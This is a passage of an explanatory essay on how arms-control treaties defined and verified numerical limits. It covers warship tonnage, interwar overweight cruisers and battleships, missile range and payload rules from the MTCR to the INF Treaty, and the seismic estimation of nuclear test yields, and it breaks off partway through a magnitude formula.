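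Missile hits show a similar pattern. Schulte (1994), in *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles*, gathered 30 cases of warships hit since 1967. On average, it took 1.2 hits to put a ship out of action and 1.8 to sink it. The fitted curve for the number of French Exocet missiles needed to disable a ship of D tons was 0.0057 × (ln D)^2.66. This gives about one missile at 1,000 tons and 1.9 at 7,000, so a ship seven times larger takes about twice as many hits to disable. Displacement explained only 44% of the variation in the hits needed to disable a ship and 38% for sinking, and Schulte warned against using the curves above 7,000 tons.

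Two-thirds is probably the best single guess for q. Carlson, who designs naval wargames, changed his value from 0.8 to two-thirds after working through historical cases. The change raised his damage rating for one American destroyer class from 96 points to 162. If two-thirds is right, counting tons slightly undervalues a fleet of smaller ships. In the example above, the single ship needs 46,000 tons instead of 40,000. Differences in construction, and luck, can easily have a larger effect. Ungaro and Gualeni note in *An Overview of Warships Damage Data from 1967 to 2013* that nobody has a comprehensive damage database that would narrow the range.

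### Whole navies

In *Power at Sea* (2014), the political scientists Crisher and Souva measured every country's naval power from 1865 to 2011 by adding up the tonnage of its active warships. *Power at sea 2.0* (2026) extends the series to 2025 and adds twenty variables so that researchers can compare several measures.

Such data can show who had the largest fleet in a given year, when Japan overtook France, or how concentrated sea power was. They cannot show that tonnage measures power, because the dataset defines power as tonnage. The ships counted in 1900 also have little in common with those counted in 1980. For modern fleets, some analysts prefer to count weapons. CIMSEC's *Battle Force Missiles* counts the larger missiles a fleet carries, since ships generally cannot reload them at sea.

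A proper test would compare the tonnage on each side with the outcome across many battles. Severini's *Replication Data for*, a study of military effectiveness in naval warfare, includes records of ships and battles that could be used for this. The sample would still contain too few mismatched battles, because an admiral whose fleet is badly outweighed usually avoids fighting.

### When the heavier side lost

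On 24 May 1941 the British ships *Hood* and *Prince of Wales* met the *Bismarck* and the heavy cruiser *Prinz Eugen* in the Denmark Strait. According to the Battleship Bismarck Website, the *Hood* displaced 43,144 metric tons and the *Prince of Wales*'s sister ship 38,600. Together the British ships had about a third more tonnage than the German ships, and eighteen heavy guns against eight. Within minutes a German shell set off the *Hood*'s magazines, and the ship blew up. The *Prince of Wales*, so new that its gun turrets kept breaking down, was damaged and withdrew, although one of its hits made the *Bismarck* lose enough fuel to end its raid.

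Some of this was chance, but the *Hood* was also an old ship, begun in 1916. Admiral Jones's cruiser formula of 1929, which deducted 2% for each year of age, would have cut its value to 58% and made the two sides about equal.

Surprise and the division of the Allied force mattered more than the ships in the night battle off Savo Island, near Guadalcanal, on 9 August 1942. The Allies had eight cruisers and fifteen destroyers guarding the landings, and the Japanese had seven cruisers and one destroyer. The Japanese surprised the Allies and destroyed four heavy cruisers in about 37 minutes, killing more than 1,000 sailors (Quantock, 2002, *Disaster at Savo Island, 1942*). The Allied commanders had split their force to cover several approaches, so the ships that made up much of its tonnage never fired, and those that did fight roughly matched the Japanese in weight.

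Hughes, drawing on Beall's model of the battle, concludes that the American plan was so faulty that Japan would have had the advantage even without surprise. He also summarises a 1985 thesis by Lieutenant T. J. McKearney on eleven night actions in the Solomon Islands. Before the war, the US Navy had practised long-range gunnery by day, while the Japanese had trained to fire torpedo salvoes at night. The Americans did badly until 1943, when they learned to find the enemy by radar and attack with torpedoes.

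These battles also mixed types of ship, which is where tonnage is least reliable as a measure. In July 1943 Japanese destroyers hit the American light cruiser *Helena* with five torpedoes, and the U.S. Navy recorded that the hull sank in seven minutes. The *Helena* displaced about five times as much as one of its attackers. A torpedo does the same damage whether the ship that fired it weighs 2,000 tons or 10,000, so no measure based on weight could have correctly valued those destroyers.

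Tonnage was a much better measure among battleships of the same generation, partly because the treaty capped them at 35,000 tons. If both navies build ships of the same size, D is the same for both, and the fleet with more tons comes out stronger whatever the true value of q.

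## Defining the number: standard displacement and overweight ships

A warship gets lighter at sea as it burns fuel and its crew uses up stores, so a cap of 35,000 tons meant little until the navies agreed on what a ship should be carrying when weighed. The treaty that Harding and Hughes secured in 1922 used *standard displacement*, the weight of a ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea". This included the ammunition, provisions, drinking water and stores it would carry in war, "but without fuel or reserve feed water", which is the spare fresh water for the boilers. Somogyi and Blanton point out that no ship was ever in this condition.

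The drafters also defined a ton as the British ton of 2,240 pounds (1,016 kg). The cap of 35,000 tons therefore equaled 35,560 metric tons, or 39,200 of the 2,000-pound tons that Americans use on land. If a country recorded its tonnage in metric tons, the figure was converted to British tons.

The definition applied only to ships completed later. Existing ships kept the ratings their navies had given them under national rules, so the 1922 fleet totals were sums of weights that the five countries had measured in different ways.

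### Why fuel did not count

According to Somogyi and Blanton, the Americans objected to weighing ships with a fixed fraction of their fuel and stores on board, because American ships had to cross the Pacific while Italy's needed only to cross the Mediterranean. If fuel counted in full, a 10,000-ton cruiser carrying 2,400 tons of oil would have 7,600 tons left for hull, engines, guns and armour, while one carrying 1,200 tons would have 8,800, or 16% more. Leaving fuel out removed most of this disadvantage, but not all of it, because a ship with large tanks still needs a bigger hull to hold them. Some accounts say the British made the same argument on behalf of their scattered empire, and both navies had reason to make it.

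The exclusion also encouraged designers to look for weight they could describe as not part of the ship. The best-known case is Britain's *Nelson* and *Rodney*, which entered service in 1927. Behind the outer hull they had an empty compartment and then a water-filled one, to absorb the blast of a torpedo. Naval Gazing's *G3 and Nelson* gives the weight of this water as 2,870 tons, enough to make the ship sit 23 inches deeper and slow it by about a third of a knot. The British held that the water did not count because it was not part of the ship's standard load. They also tried to hide the arrangement from the other powers, but most of them noticed it.

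The two ships weighed about 33,300 to 33,700 tons without the water, which was under the cap, and about 36,200 to 36,600 tons with it, which was 3% to 5% over. The British reading was weak, because protective water is neither fuel nor reserve feed water and the crew would certainly have carried it in war. Filling the same spaces with fuel oil, as American designers did, would have avoided the argument.

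Neither the 1930 nor the 1936 treaty settled the point. The 1930 text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, kept the old definition for surface ships, but its definition for submarines explicitly excluded ballast water, drinking water and lubricating oil. The 1936 treaty repeated the surface-ship definition almost word for word.

Even the stores that did count were open to interpretation. In January 1931 Commander Bellairs, a British MP, asked the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, how it calculated standard displacement and whether other navies did the same. According to Hansard (1931), the Admiralty answered that it allowed 320 pounds for each man and his belongings, and the Royal Navy's usual number of rounds for each gun. It did not know what weight per man, how much ammunition or how many days' food other navies allowed.

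These gaps were small. The *Nelson*'s crew of 1,361 came to 194 tons at 320 pounds a man. Ammunition mattered more, but on the German battleship *Bismarck* it was only about 3% of the standard displacement, so counting half-empty magazines would have saved less than 2%. Differences of interpretation could explain a ship a few per cent overweight, but not one 20% over.

### The 3,000-ton allowance

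The treaty let navies modernise the old ships they kept, but only to protect them against aircraft and submarines. They could add up to 3,000 tons of anti-torpedo bulges and deck armour to each ship. Using the whole allowance on fifteen battleships would have added 45,000 tons, more than the weight of a new battleship. Somogyi and Blanton note that thicker decks would also have helped in a long-range gun duel, where shells fall steeply, though the delegates seem not to have realised this.

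The rules barred changes to the "general type of mounting" of the main guns, and governments disagreed about what that covered. The United States at first thought the rules forbade altering its guns to point higher, which would have increased their range. Britain thought such changes were legal, and the United States later agreed.

The Americans made their boldest use of the allowance on two aircraft carriers, the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. The treaty capped carriers at 27,000 tons but let each country build two of up to 33,000 tons, using hulls it would otherwise have scrapped. A Navy plan from early 1922 on Shipscribe shows a converted battlecruiser at exactly 33,000 tons under the treaty definition, but the finished ships weighed about 36,000 tons. The Navy held that the extra 3,000 tons fell under the modernisation allowance, and it listed the ships at 33,000 tons with an asterisk.

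This was a stretch, because the clause covered the reconstruction of existing ships and the Navy was converting unfinished hulls. It also saved 6,000 tons for other carriers, because the pair counted as 66,000 tons of the American carrier allowance of 135,000 instead of their true 72,000. But the Americans at least had a legal argument, and readers of the list could see from the asterisk that the entry needed explaining.

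### Declared and actual weight

The table compares the tonnage governments declared, or the cap they were building to, with the ships' actual weights, in tons of 2,240 pounds. These weights are rounded, and reference works often differ on them by several hundred tons.

| Ship | Navy and type | Declared or permitted | Actual | Difference | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Admiral Hipper* | German heavy cruiser | 10,000 | 14,000 | +40% | False declaration |
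| *Mogami* | Japanese light cruiser | 8,500 | 11,200 | +32% | False declaration |
| *Bismarck* | German battleship | 35,000 | 43,300 | +24% | False declaration |
| *Gorizia* | Italian heavy cruiser | 10,000 | 11,700 | +17% | False declaration |
| *Littorio* | Italian battleship | 35,000 | 40,700 | +16% | False declaration |
| *Lexington* | American carrier | 33,000 | 36,000 | +9% | Disputed use of the allowance |
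| *King George V* | British battleship | 35,000 | 38,000 | +9% | Completed in wartime |
| *Pensacola* | American heavy cruiser | 10,000 | 9,100 | −9% | Design error |

For the *Bismarck*, some works give a standard displacement of 41,700 metric tons instead of the 43,978 used for the table, which would make it 17% overweight. Japan began no new battleships while the treaties bound it, but it rebuilt old ones. After its reconstruction ended in early 1936, the *Nagato* was about 5,000 tons heavier than its treaty rating, although the treaty allowed an increase of only 3,000.

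Honest designers missed the target in both directions. The *Nelson*'s team had never worked to a fixed limit before and saved weight wherever it could, even laying fir decks instead of teak, and the ship came in more than 1,000 tons under. The *Pensacola*'s designers left 900 tons unused even though the ship was thinly armoured. Errors of this size make it hard to accuse anyone of cheating over a ship that is 5% or even 9% too heavy, but five ships that are all at least 16% too heavy are harder to explain as mistakes.

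The evidence that Japan knowingly understated the *Mogami*'s displacement is stronger than the size of the gap alone. The Japanese naval staff wanted fifteen 155 mm guns, a speed of 37 knots and armour like that of the heavy cruisers. Navypedia reports that the design had already reached 9,500 tons in 1931, despite extensive welding to lighten the hull, so the Japanese knew that the 8,500-ton figure was false. That figure let Japan build more cruisers as well as better ones. The four ships of the class took up 34,000 tons of its light-cruiser allowance of 100,450, but would have taken up nearly 45,000 at their true weight.

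Ships also gained weight after they were designed. Trials in 1935 showed that the *Mogami* was top-heavy and its hull too weak, so the Japanese had to add steel and bulges, and by the end of the decade it weighed well over 12,000 tons. The British finished the *King George V* in late 1940, when war had made the limits irrelevant. Somogyi and Blanton say that nearly all the battleships designed under the treaties came out overweight for this reason. A ship's wartime weight is therefore poor evidence that its government cheated in peacetime.

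### Why nobody caught it

The treaties relied on each government to report the details of its own ships, and gave nobody the right to go aboard and check them. For a new capital ship or carrier, the 1922 treaty required the standard displacement, length, beam (width) and draught (depth in the water) when work began and again on completion. From 1930 governments had a month to send similar details for smaller ships. The 1936 treaty also required governments to report their building programmes each year and to send details of each ship four months before construction started.

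The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), by historians at a California college, reports that none of the naval treaties created a control agency and finds no evidence that anyone considered one. Governments apparently planned to rely on their naval attachés, the officers posted to embassies abroad. The attachés rarely complained that they lacked information, except about whether Japan was fortifying its Pacific islands.

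An attaché could have tried to estimate a ship's weight from its dimensions. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class*, an American recognition sheet from October 1942, lists the *Mogami* as 630 feet long at the waterline and 59 feet 9 inches wide, with a draught of 14 feet 9 inches. A box of that size would hold 555,000 cubic feet of seawater, which weighs about 15,900 tons at 35 cubic feet to the ton. A ship of 8,500 tons would fill 54% of the box, a normal figure for a slender, fast cruiser. The estimate would therefore have supported the Japanese declaration, because the listed draught was also false.

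At its true weight the ship would have floated about three and a half feet deeper. But the sheet lists 2,400 tons of oil, and a full load would lower it in the water by more than three feet. An observer reading the draught marks in harbour could not have told an overweight cruiser with nearly empty tanks from a correctly declared one with full tanks. Leaving out fuel made the definition fairer between navies but harder to check from a quayside. Somogyi and Blanton think a navy could hide perhaps 30% of excess weight by reporting a false draught, and that cheating beyond this would become increasingly obvious.

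Intelligence officers did suspect that declared figures were false. Britain's Director of Naval Construction concluded from the *Bismarck*'s declared shape, which was broad and shallow, that the Germans meant to use it in the Baltic against the Soviet Union. By early 1937 some officers in the Naval Intelligence Division argued that the Germans were lying and that the ship was bigger, deeper and able to raid far into the ocean. Their view was unwelcome while the government was trying to appease Hitler. The American sheet of 1942 listed the *Mogami* at both the official 8,500 tons and an estimated 14,000, which was too high, and it still used the false draught.

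The clearest discovery of an overweight ship came by accident in August 1936, when an explosion of aviation fuel damaged the bow of the *Gorizia* off Spain and the ship put into British Gibraltar for repairs. Last Stand on Zombie Island, a naval history blog, reports that dockyard workers and naval staff could easily see that it was much heavier and better armoured than its published specifications. They reported this to their superiors, but Anthony Eden, the Foreign Secretary, never raised it with Rome. He may have thought the accusation would gain him little. The usual remedy for a violation was to release the other parties from the treaty, and Britain wanted the limits to last.

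Historians writing in 1968 concluded that the signatories had honoured the naval treaties, and that the evidence did not support the charge at the Nuremberg trials that Germany had built oversized capital ships. The *Bismarck*'s weight contradicts them. They also observed that agreements with elaborate inspection had more recorded violations than those that relied on good faith, and attributed this to whether the victors had imposed the terms or the parties had negotiated them. That may be part of the explanation, but inspectors also find violations that would otherwise go unrecorded, so an agreement without inspectors can have a clean record even if parties are cheating.

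### What the extra weight bought

The square law gives a rough estimate of how much the extra weight matters. If a ship's firepower grows in proportion to its weight and its staying power grows as weight to the two-thirds, their product grows as weight to the five-thirds. For a ship 15% overweight, that product is 1.15^(5/3), or about 1.26, times that of a ship at its declared weight. Because the law squares the number of ships, this is equivalent to having √1.26 times as many ships, or about 12% more. The *Bismarck*, at 24% over, was equivalent to roughly 1.2 ships of 35,000 tons.

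Building ships 12% overweight matters across a whole fleet. Japan accepted 60% of American capital-ship tonnage after its planners had asked for 70%. A Japanese battle fleet built 12% overweight would have fought like one with about 67% of American tonnage, recovering most of what Japan's diplomats had given up.

For a single ship, the effect depends on where the designer puts the extra tons. They gave a battleship a modest improvement, which for the *Bismarck* was about 22 mm of a 320 mm belt of side armour. A cruiser had much less weight to spare after its hull, engines and guns, so an extra 1,700 tons could greatly improve its protection. The *Gorizia* had a 150 mm belt, which protected it much better against another cruiser's 8-inch guns than the 70 mm belt of Italy's earlier *Trento* class, which was only slightly over 10,000 tons. Some of the added armour came from accepting a lower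 speed, but much of it came from breaking the limit.

Thicker armour did not save the cruisers *Zara* and *Fiume*. In March 1941 British battleships surprised them at night off Cape Matapan, opened fire from less than 4,000 yards and wrecked both within minutes. Against 15-inch shells at that distance, a 150 mm belt was little better than a 70 mm one.

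## Defining a two-part limit: missile range and payload

Standard displacement at least gave each ship one figure, but a missile has no single range, because it flies further with a light warhead than with a heavy one. A 300 km missile therefore has that range only with a particular payload, and a limit on range alone lets the owner choose the payload.

### Why a lighter warhead flies further

A rocket gains speed by throwing burnt propellant out behind it. The formula for the gain, which the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903, is

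Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

where Δv is the speed gained, vₑ the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the rocket's mass at launch, m₁ its mass once the propellant has gone, and ln the natural logarithm. The warhead counts in both masses but makes up a far larger share of the second. Taking weight off it raises the ratio m₀/m₁, and with it the speed.

At ranges of a few hundred kilometres, where the curve of the Earth hardly matters, a missile travelling at speed v when its engine stops can land about v²/g away, with g equal to 9.81 m/s². So 10% more speed gives 21% more range.

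A hypothetical rocket has an empty body of 1,100 kg, 3,800 kg of propellant and an exhaust speed of 2,300 m/s. Gravity and air resistance reduce its speed by 650 m/s on the way up. With a 1,000 kg warhead, it weighs 5,900 kg at launch and 2,100 kg when the engine stops. The formula gives 2,300 × ln(2.81), or 2,376 m/s. Subtracting the losses leaves 1,726 m/s, enough for a range of about 300 km. In the table, only the warhead mass changes.

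| Warhead | Weight at launch | Weight when the engine stops | Speed when the engine stops | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 5,900 kg | 2,100 kg | 1,726 m/s | 304 km |
| 750 kg | 5,650 kg | 1,850 kg | 1,918 m/s | 375 km |
| 500 kg | 5,400 kg | 1,600 kg | 2,148 m/s | 470 km |
| 250 kg | 5,150 kg | 1,350 kg | 2,429 m/s | 602 km |

A real missile would not follow these figures exactly, because its losses change with the flight path and its body has to survive a faster descent. But the first row is close to the Soviet Scud-B, which carried about a tonne for 300 km. Iraq showed in the 1980s how far the range of such a missile could be extended.

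During the Iran-Iraq War, Iran's Scuds could reach Baghdad, but Iraq's could not reach Tehran, roughly 500 km from the nearest Iraqi territory. Iraqi engineers cut the warhead to about 500 kg and lengthened the tanks to hold about a tonne more propellant. The resulting missile, the Al-Hussein, flew 600 to 650 km. Iraq fired nearly 200 of them at Iranian cities in early 1988 and used them in 1991 against Israel, which was also beyond the range of an ordinary Scud fired from Iraq. Giving the hypothetical rocket a 500 kg warhead, 1,000 kg more propellant and 100 kg more tank increases its range to about 600 km, and the lighter warhead alone accounts for more than half of the gain.

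The change made the missiles unstable in the air, and many broke up as they came down. But the Nautilus Institute found no evidence that the instability kept them from reaching their designed range.

### Where 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres came from

The seven governments that set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 wanted to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, so they needed a limit that would stay clear even if a missile carried a lighter warhead. Richard Speier, who had spent ten years of his US government career on the regime's rules, explained the two numbers in *Prepared Statement by Richard Speier Before the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee Hearing* (1997). The 500 kg payload was the weight of a relatively unsophisticated nuclear warhead, and the 300 km range was the strategic distance in "the most compact theaters" where someone might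 use one.

A Canadian government release, summarised in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994), gave a similar reason for the weight limit, which was that new nuclear states would probably start with heavy, crude bombs. Its reason for the range limit differed slightly, as it matched 300 km to most of the likely theatres, not only the smallest. It also called the figure a convenient and achievable basis for export controls, which is probably a good part of why it was chosen.

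Speier's version fits the geography better. Iraq needed a range of about 500 km to hit Tehran, and even in Korea 300 km proved too short for military purposes. Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* (2021) records that South Korea promised Washington in 1979 to keep its missiles under 180 km. The United States raised this limit to 300 km in 2001 and to 800 km with a 500 kg payload in 2012, so that the South could target all of North Korea. The two governments dropped the limit in 2021.

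Payload weight is only a rough proxy for whether a missile can carry a nuclear bomb, because the bomb also has to fit. The Nautilus Institute made this point about a slim American naval interceptor, whose body was narrow for a crude nuclear warhead regardless of how much weight it could lift. Chemical and biological weapons can be much lighter than 500 kg, so a missile below that limit may still be able to carry them, and in 1993 the members of the Missile Technology Control Regime extended it to cover these weapons.

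### How the regime measures the pair

A missile falls in Category I if it is "capable of delivering" at least 500 kg to at least 300 km, and members should nearly always refuse to export it. Classification depends on what the missile could do, even if its maker lists different figures. A missile advertised as carrying 1,000 kg over 290 km belongs in Category I if it could carry 500 kg to 470 km. One that can carry 100 kg for 600 km but could not carry 500 kg as far as 300 km falls outside Category I, but it still needs an export licence because Category II covers any complete missile with a range of at least 300 km.

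The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines *range* as the greatest distance the missile can travel in stable flight, measured along the Earth's surface, with full tanks, in still air, on whatever trajectory takes it furthest. Governments must ignore limits such as the reach of a radio link, so a seller cannot lower a missile's calculated range by giving it a weak transmitter. *Payload* is everything the missile carries that does not keep it flying, including the fuzes, any decoys, and brackets that technicians could remove without weakening the structure.

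Two missiles delivering the same explosive can have different payloads, depending on whether the warhead separates in flight. If it separates, the payload includes its whole re-entry vehicle, the shell that protects it on the way down. If it stays attached, the payload includes the munition and its removable fittings but not the missile's own nose.

Under the annex, governments reviewing a sale must also "take account of the ability to trade off" range and payload. MTCR (2017), a US government handbook for such reviews, gives the example of a space rocket built to put a satellite of less than 500 kg into orbit. Used as a weapon, the rocket might carry more than 500 kg further than 300 km. Speier likewise said that civilian rockets were covered because they are interchangeable with ballistic missiles.

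The range of a jet-powered cruise missile depends on how high it flies, because thin air lets a jet go further on the same fuel. France and Britain sold the United Arab Emirates a cruise missile called Black Shaheen, which they said had a range of less than 300 km. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2020), they had calculated its range at sea level. The Americans calculated it at altitude and got more than 400 km, which made it a sale that members should almost never approve rather than an ordinary export. In 2002 the members standardised the method, and the annex now requires range to be calculated for a one-way flight on the most fuel-efficient profile.

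Members still calculate range and payload themselves, and none can veto another's exports. The careful definition leaves less room for argument, but a seller can still offer a missile with a range of 280 or 290 km.

### "Heavy" missiles and throw-weight

The United States and the Soviet Union could already reach each other's territory, so in their strategic treaties they were concerned with how much each missile could deliver. The usual measure was *throw-weight*, roughly the weight of the warheads plus the final stage that aims and releases them.

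In the SALT I agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to convert launchers for "light" intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) into launchers for "heavy" ones. The Americans had in mind the SS-9, then the largest Soviet missile, but the agreement did not define "heavy". *Safeguard in SALT*, a hostile American essay of the time, complained that the Soviets had expressly refused a definition and that the US delegation had merely recorded its own view in a unilateral statement. The essay was partisan but right about the missing definition. The Soviet Union replaced many of its SS-11 missiles with the SS-19, which had more than three times the throw-weight, without breaking any agreed rule.

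SALT II, signed in 1979, defined a heavy ICBM. The treaty text, reproduced in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, classes an ICBM as heavy if either its launch weight or its throw-weight exceeds that of the heaviest light ICBM already deployed. That missile was the SS-19. Without the launch-weight test, a designer could have put a modest load on a very big rocket and enlarged the load later. The treaty also replaced SALT I's vague rule against "significantly" larger silos with a 32% limit on any increase in volume, equivalent to making a silo 15% wider and no deeper.

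START I, signed in 1991, turned the comparison into numbers by defining a heavy ICBM as one with a launch weight above 106,000 kg or a throw-weight above 4,350 kg, according to the definitions on the Federation of American Scientists site. The SS-19 weighed about 105,600 kg and had a throw-weight of 4,350 kg, so it narrowly counted as light. The Washington treaty had similarly set its cruiser limit just above Britain's Hawkins class.

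START I also capped each side's total throw-weight at 3,600 metric tons. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight* counted a missile already in service at the greatest throw-weight seen in any of its flight tests. For a new ICBM, the figure could not be lower than the weight the missile could theoretically carry 11,000 km. Without that floor, a country could have tested a new missile only with light loads over very long distances, declared a small throw-weight, and put heavier loads on it afterwards.

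The country developing the missile did this calculation by its own methods, but under fixed assumptions: a round Earth that does not rotate, no atmosphere during descent, full tanks, and at most 1% of solid propellant or 2% of liquid propellant left unburnt. No missile flies under those conditions, just as no warship put to sea at its standard displacement, but the assumptions gave both sides the same artificial case to calculate.

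The missile limits of these decades combined distance and weight in different ways. The last rows of the table are from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles.

| Limit | Distance | Weight | How to find the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Technology Control Regime, Category I | 300 km or more | 500 kg or more | Calculate the best possible flight |
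| START I, heavy ICBM | None | Over 106,000 kg at launch, or 4,350 kg of throw-weight | Test flights, with a calculated floor for new types |
| UN limit on Iraq, 1991 | Over 150 km | None | Not stated |
| INF Treaty, ballistic missiles | 500 to 5,500 km | None | Longest test flight |
| INF Treaty, cruise missiles | 500 to 5,500 km | None | Distance flown until the fuel runs out |

### Iraq's Al-Samoud 2

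After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq in Resolution 687 to give up all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km. The resolution set no payload limit. Iraq could keep building short-range missiles, and UN inspectors had to decide which of them were really short-range.

The inspectors added cruder rules that were easier to check. In 1994 they told Iraq to keep the diameter of its missiles below 600 mm, and in 1997 they forbade it to use engines from certain anti-aircraft missiles. Iraq then built the Al-Samoud 2 with such an engine and a diameter of 760 mm. A body that wide holds about 60% more per metre of length than one of 600 mm, and a 150 km missile has little need for the extra room.

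Iraq's own declarations showed flights beyond the 150 km limit, the longest of 183 km. Its officials answered that the test missiles had flown without their full load of equipment, and that a complete missile would stay within the limit. This is physically possible. For a hypothetical rocket weighing 2,000 kg fully fueled and 800 kg empty, leaving out about 70 kg is enough to increase the range from 150 km to 183 km.

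In February 2003 a panel of outside experts did calculations with Iraq's own data and concluded unanimously that both versions of the Al-Samoud 2 missile could fly more than 150 km. The panel asked for more information about a second missile, the Al-Fatah, which had flown 161 km. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, ordered Iraq to destroy the Al-Samoud 2, and Iraq had destroyed about 70 by the time the United States and its allies invaded in March.

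The panel's case was better because it did not depend on how Iraq had loaded any one test missile. But the excess was small and the limit had no stated payload, so an honest designer could have faced the same dispute. The diameter rule was easier to apply, and Iraq had plainly broken it, but it used a missile's width as a proxy for its range, and range was itself a proxy for the threat.

### The SS-23 and the INF Treaty

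The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (Arms Control Association, 1987) covers ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 km. The upper figure came from SALT II, where it was the shortest distance between the continental United States and the Soviet Union. The strategic talks already covered missiles with a longer range.

The drafters defined a ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it had flown in a test. Each side could track the other's tests from outside, and they didn't have to agree on a payload. But a government could affect the result by choosing how it tested. In 2012 Russia flew a new missile, the RS-26, about 5,800 km, so it counted as an ICBM under this definition, although later tests covered only about 2,000 km.

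In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the range of the Soviet SS-23 missile. The Soviet side put it at 400 km and had good evidence from its tests. American analysts judged from the missile's size that it could reach 500 km, which was credible with a lighter warhead. Mikhail Gorbachev conceded, to the lasting anger of some of his generals, and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 200 of the missiles.

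The negotiators listed the SS-23 by name among the missiles to abolish instead of settling its true range. The rule about test flights applied only to missiles not on the list. Under that rule, the SS-23 would have been legal if the Soviet figure was right. Naming the missile was a good solution because it ended the dispute without a calculation, but this method works only for weapons that exist when the treaty is signed.

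### Russia's 9M729

The treaty ended over a cruise missile. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel, so an outsider cannot determine that range from a test that stops early.

From 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) quotes the American finding that the missile met the treaty's definition, with a range between 500 and 5,500 km. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, gave the fullest public account, saying that Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 km from a mobile one.

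Each half of that programme could look lawful by itself. The treaty let the parties test a cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land if they did not intend to base it there, so they could test missiles meant for ships. A short flight from a truck did not show the missile's full range. Together the tests gave Russia a long-range missile that it could launch from a truck. Coats did not publish the tracking data, so outsiders had to rely on his account of the flights, although NATO governments backed the finding.

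Russia denied the allegations. In January 2019 its officers showed journalists and foreign attachés a launcher and a missile canister, and said the 9M729 could fly at most 480 km. They said this was 10 km less than the older 9M728 because the new missile had a heavier warhead and no extra fuel. American officials stayed away because they said a display could not prove the missile's range. They had a point, since the range depended on how much fuel was inside and how fast the engine burned it.

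The United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would withdraw from the INF Treaty, which lapsed on 2 August (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019). By then the treaty had led to the destruction of 2,692 missiles (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, *The Political Side of Missiles*).

Better evidence came from the war in Ukraine. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine more than twenty times since August, and that one had flown over 1,200 km. Ukraine has an interest in making this claim, and Russia may have modified the missile since 2019. But a missile with a true maximum range of 480 km would have needed extensive redesign to fly two and a half times as far.

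## Checking the number from outside: the yield of nuclear tests

Russia could decide how much of the 9M729's range its test flights revealed. A country that sets off a large nuclear explosion underground has less control over the evidence, because seismometers thousands of kilometres away record the shaking. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, relied on each side's ability to estimate the other's yields from abroad. The naval powers of the 1930s, by contrast, had mostly taken one another's declared tonnages on trust.

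### Why 150 kilotons

A 1963 treaty had already banned nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, leaving only underground tests. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the new limit at their Moscow summit on 3 July 1974. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), they had hoped to agree on strategic missiles and, when they could not, wanted something else to show for the meeting.

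The director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Before the Soviets replied, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger would accept nothing below 150, so he raised the American offer. Stations abroad could easily monitor explosions of any of these sizes, so the choice among them did not depend on verification. The highest limit interfered least with American weapons work and also removed a possible Soviet advantage. The United States could no longer hold large tests in Nevada because they had damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union had an isolated site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya.

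The limit took effect only in 1976, and until then both countries could test larger weapons. The Americans tested designs two to seven times above the threshold, including warheads for the planned MX and Trident II missiles. The cap therefore did little to restrain the next generation of weapons. It did not reduce the number of tests either, as the United States conducted about 220 and the Soviet Union about 278 in the fourteen years before ratification. How much a warhead's yield matters once missiles become accurate is a separate question.

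A full ban would have restrained both countries more, but their weapons designers wanted to keep testing, and a ban on small explosions is hard to verify. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that foreign stations could confidently monitor explosions above 10 kilotons, but that below one or two kilotons even a network inside the Soviet Union might not identify every hidden test. A tester can muffle a small blast by setting it off in a large cavity, which may weaken the signal seventyfold. Muffling a 150-kiloton blast at all would require a cavity more than 32 metres in radius, and one that was too small could make the signal stronger.

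After the Soviet Union broke up, seismologists gained access to records from stations in Central Asia and found 26 previously missed explosions at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, most of them below a kiloton (National Academy of Sciences, *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 2002). The test ban treaty, signed in 1996, bans all tests but is still not in force. The United States and China have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reported that President Trump had accused Russia and China of testing, which they deny.

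### From ground motion to kilotons

The fastest waves from an explosion are *P waves*, pulses of compression that travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air. According to the National Academy of Sciences, these waves lose little strength between about 2,000 and 9,000 km from their source, so stations outside a large country can monitor all of it. In July 1985, instruments in Norway recorded a quarter-kiloton Soviet test from 3,800 km away.

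Seismologists first turn the recording into a magnitude:

m = log₁₀(A / T) + B

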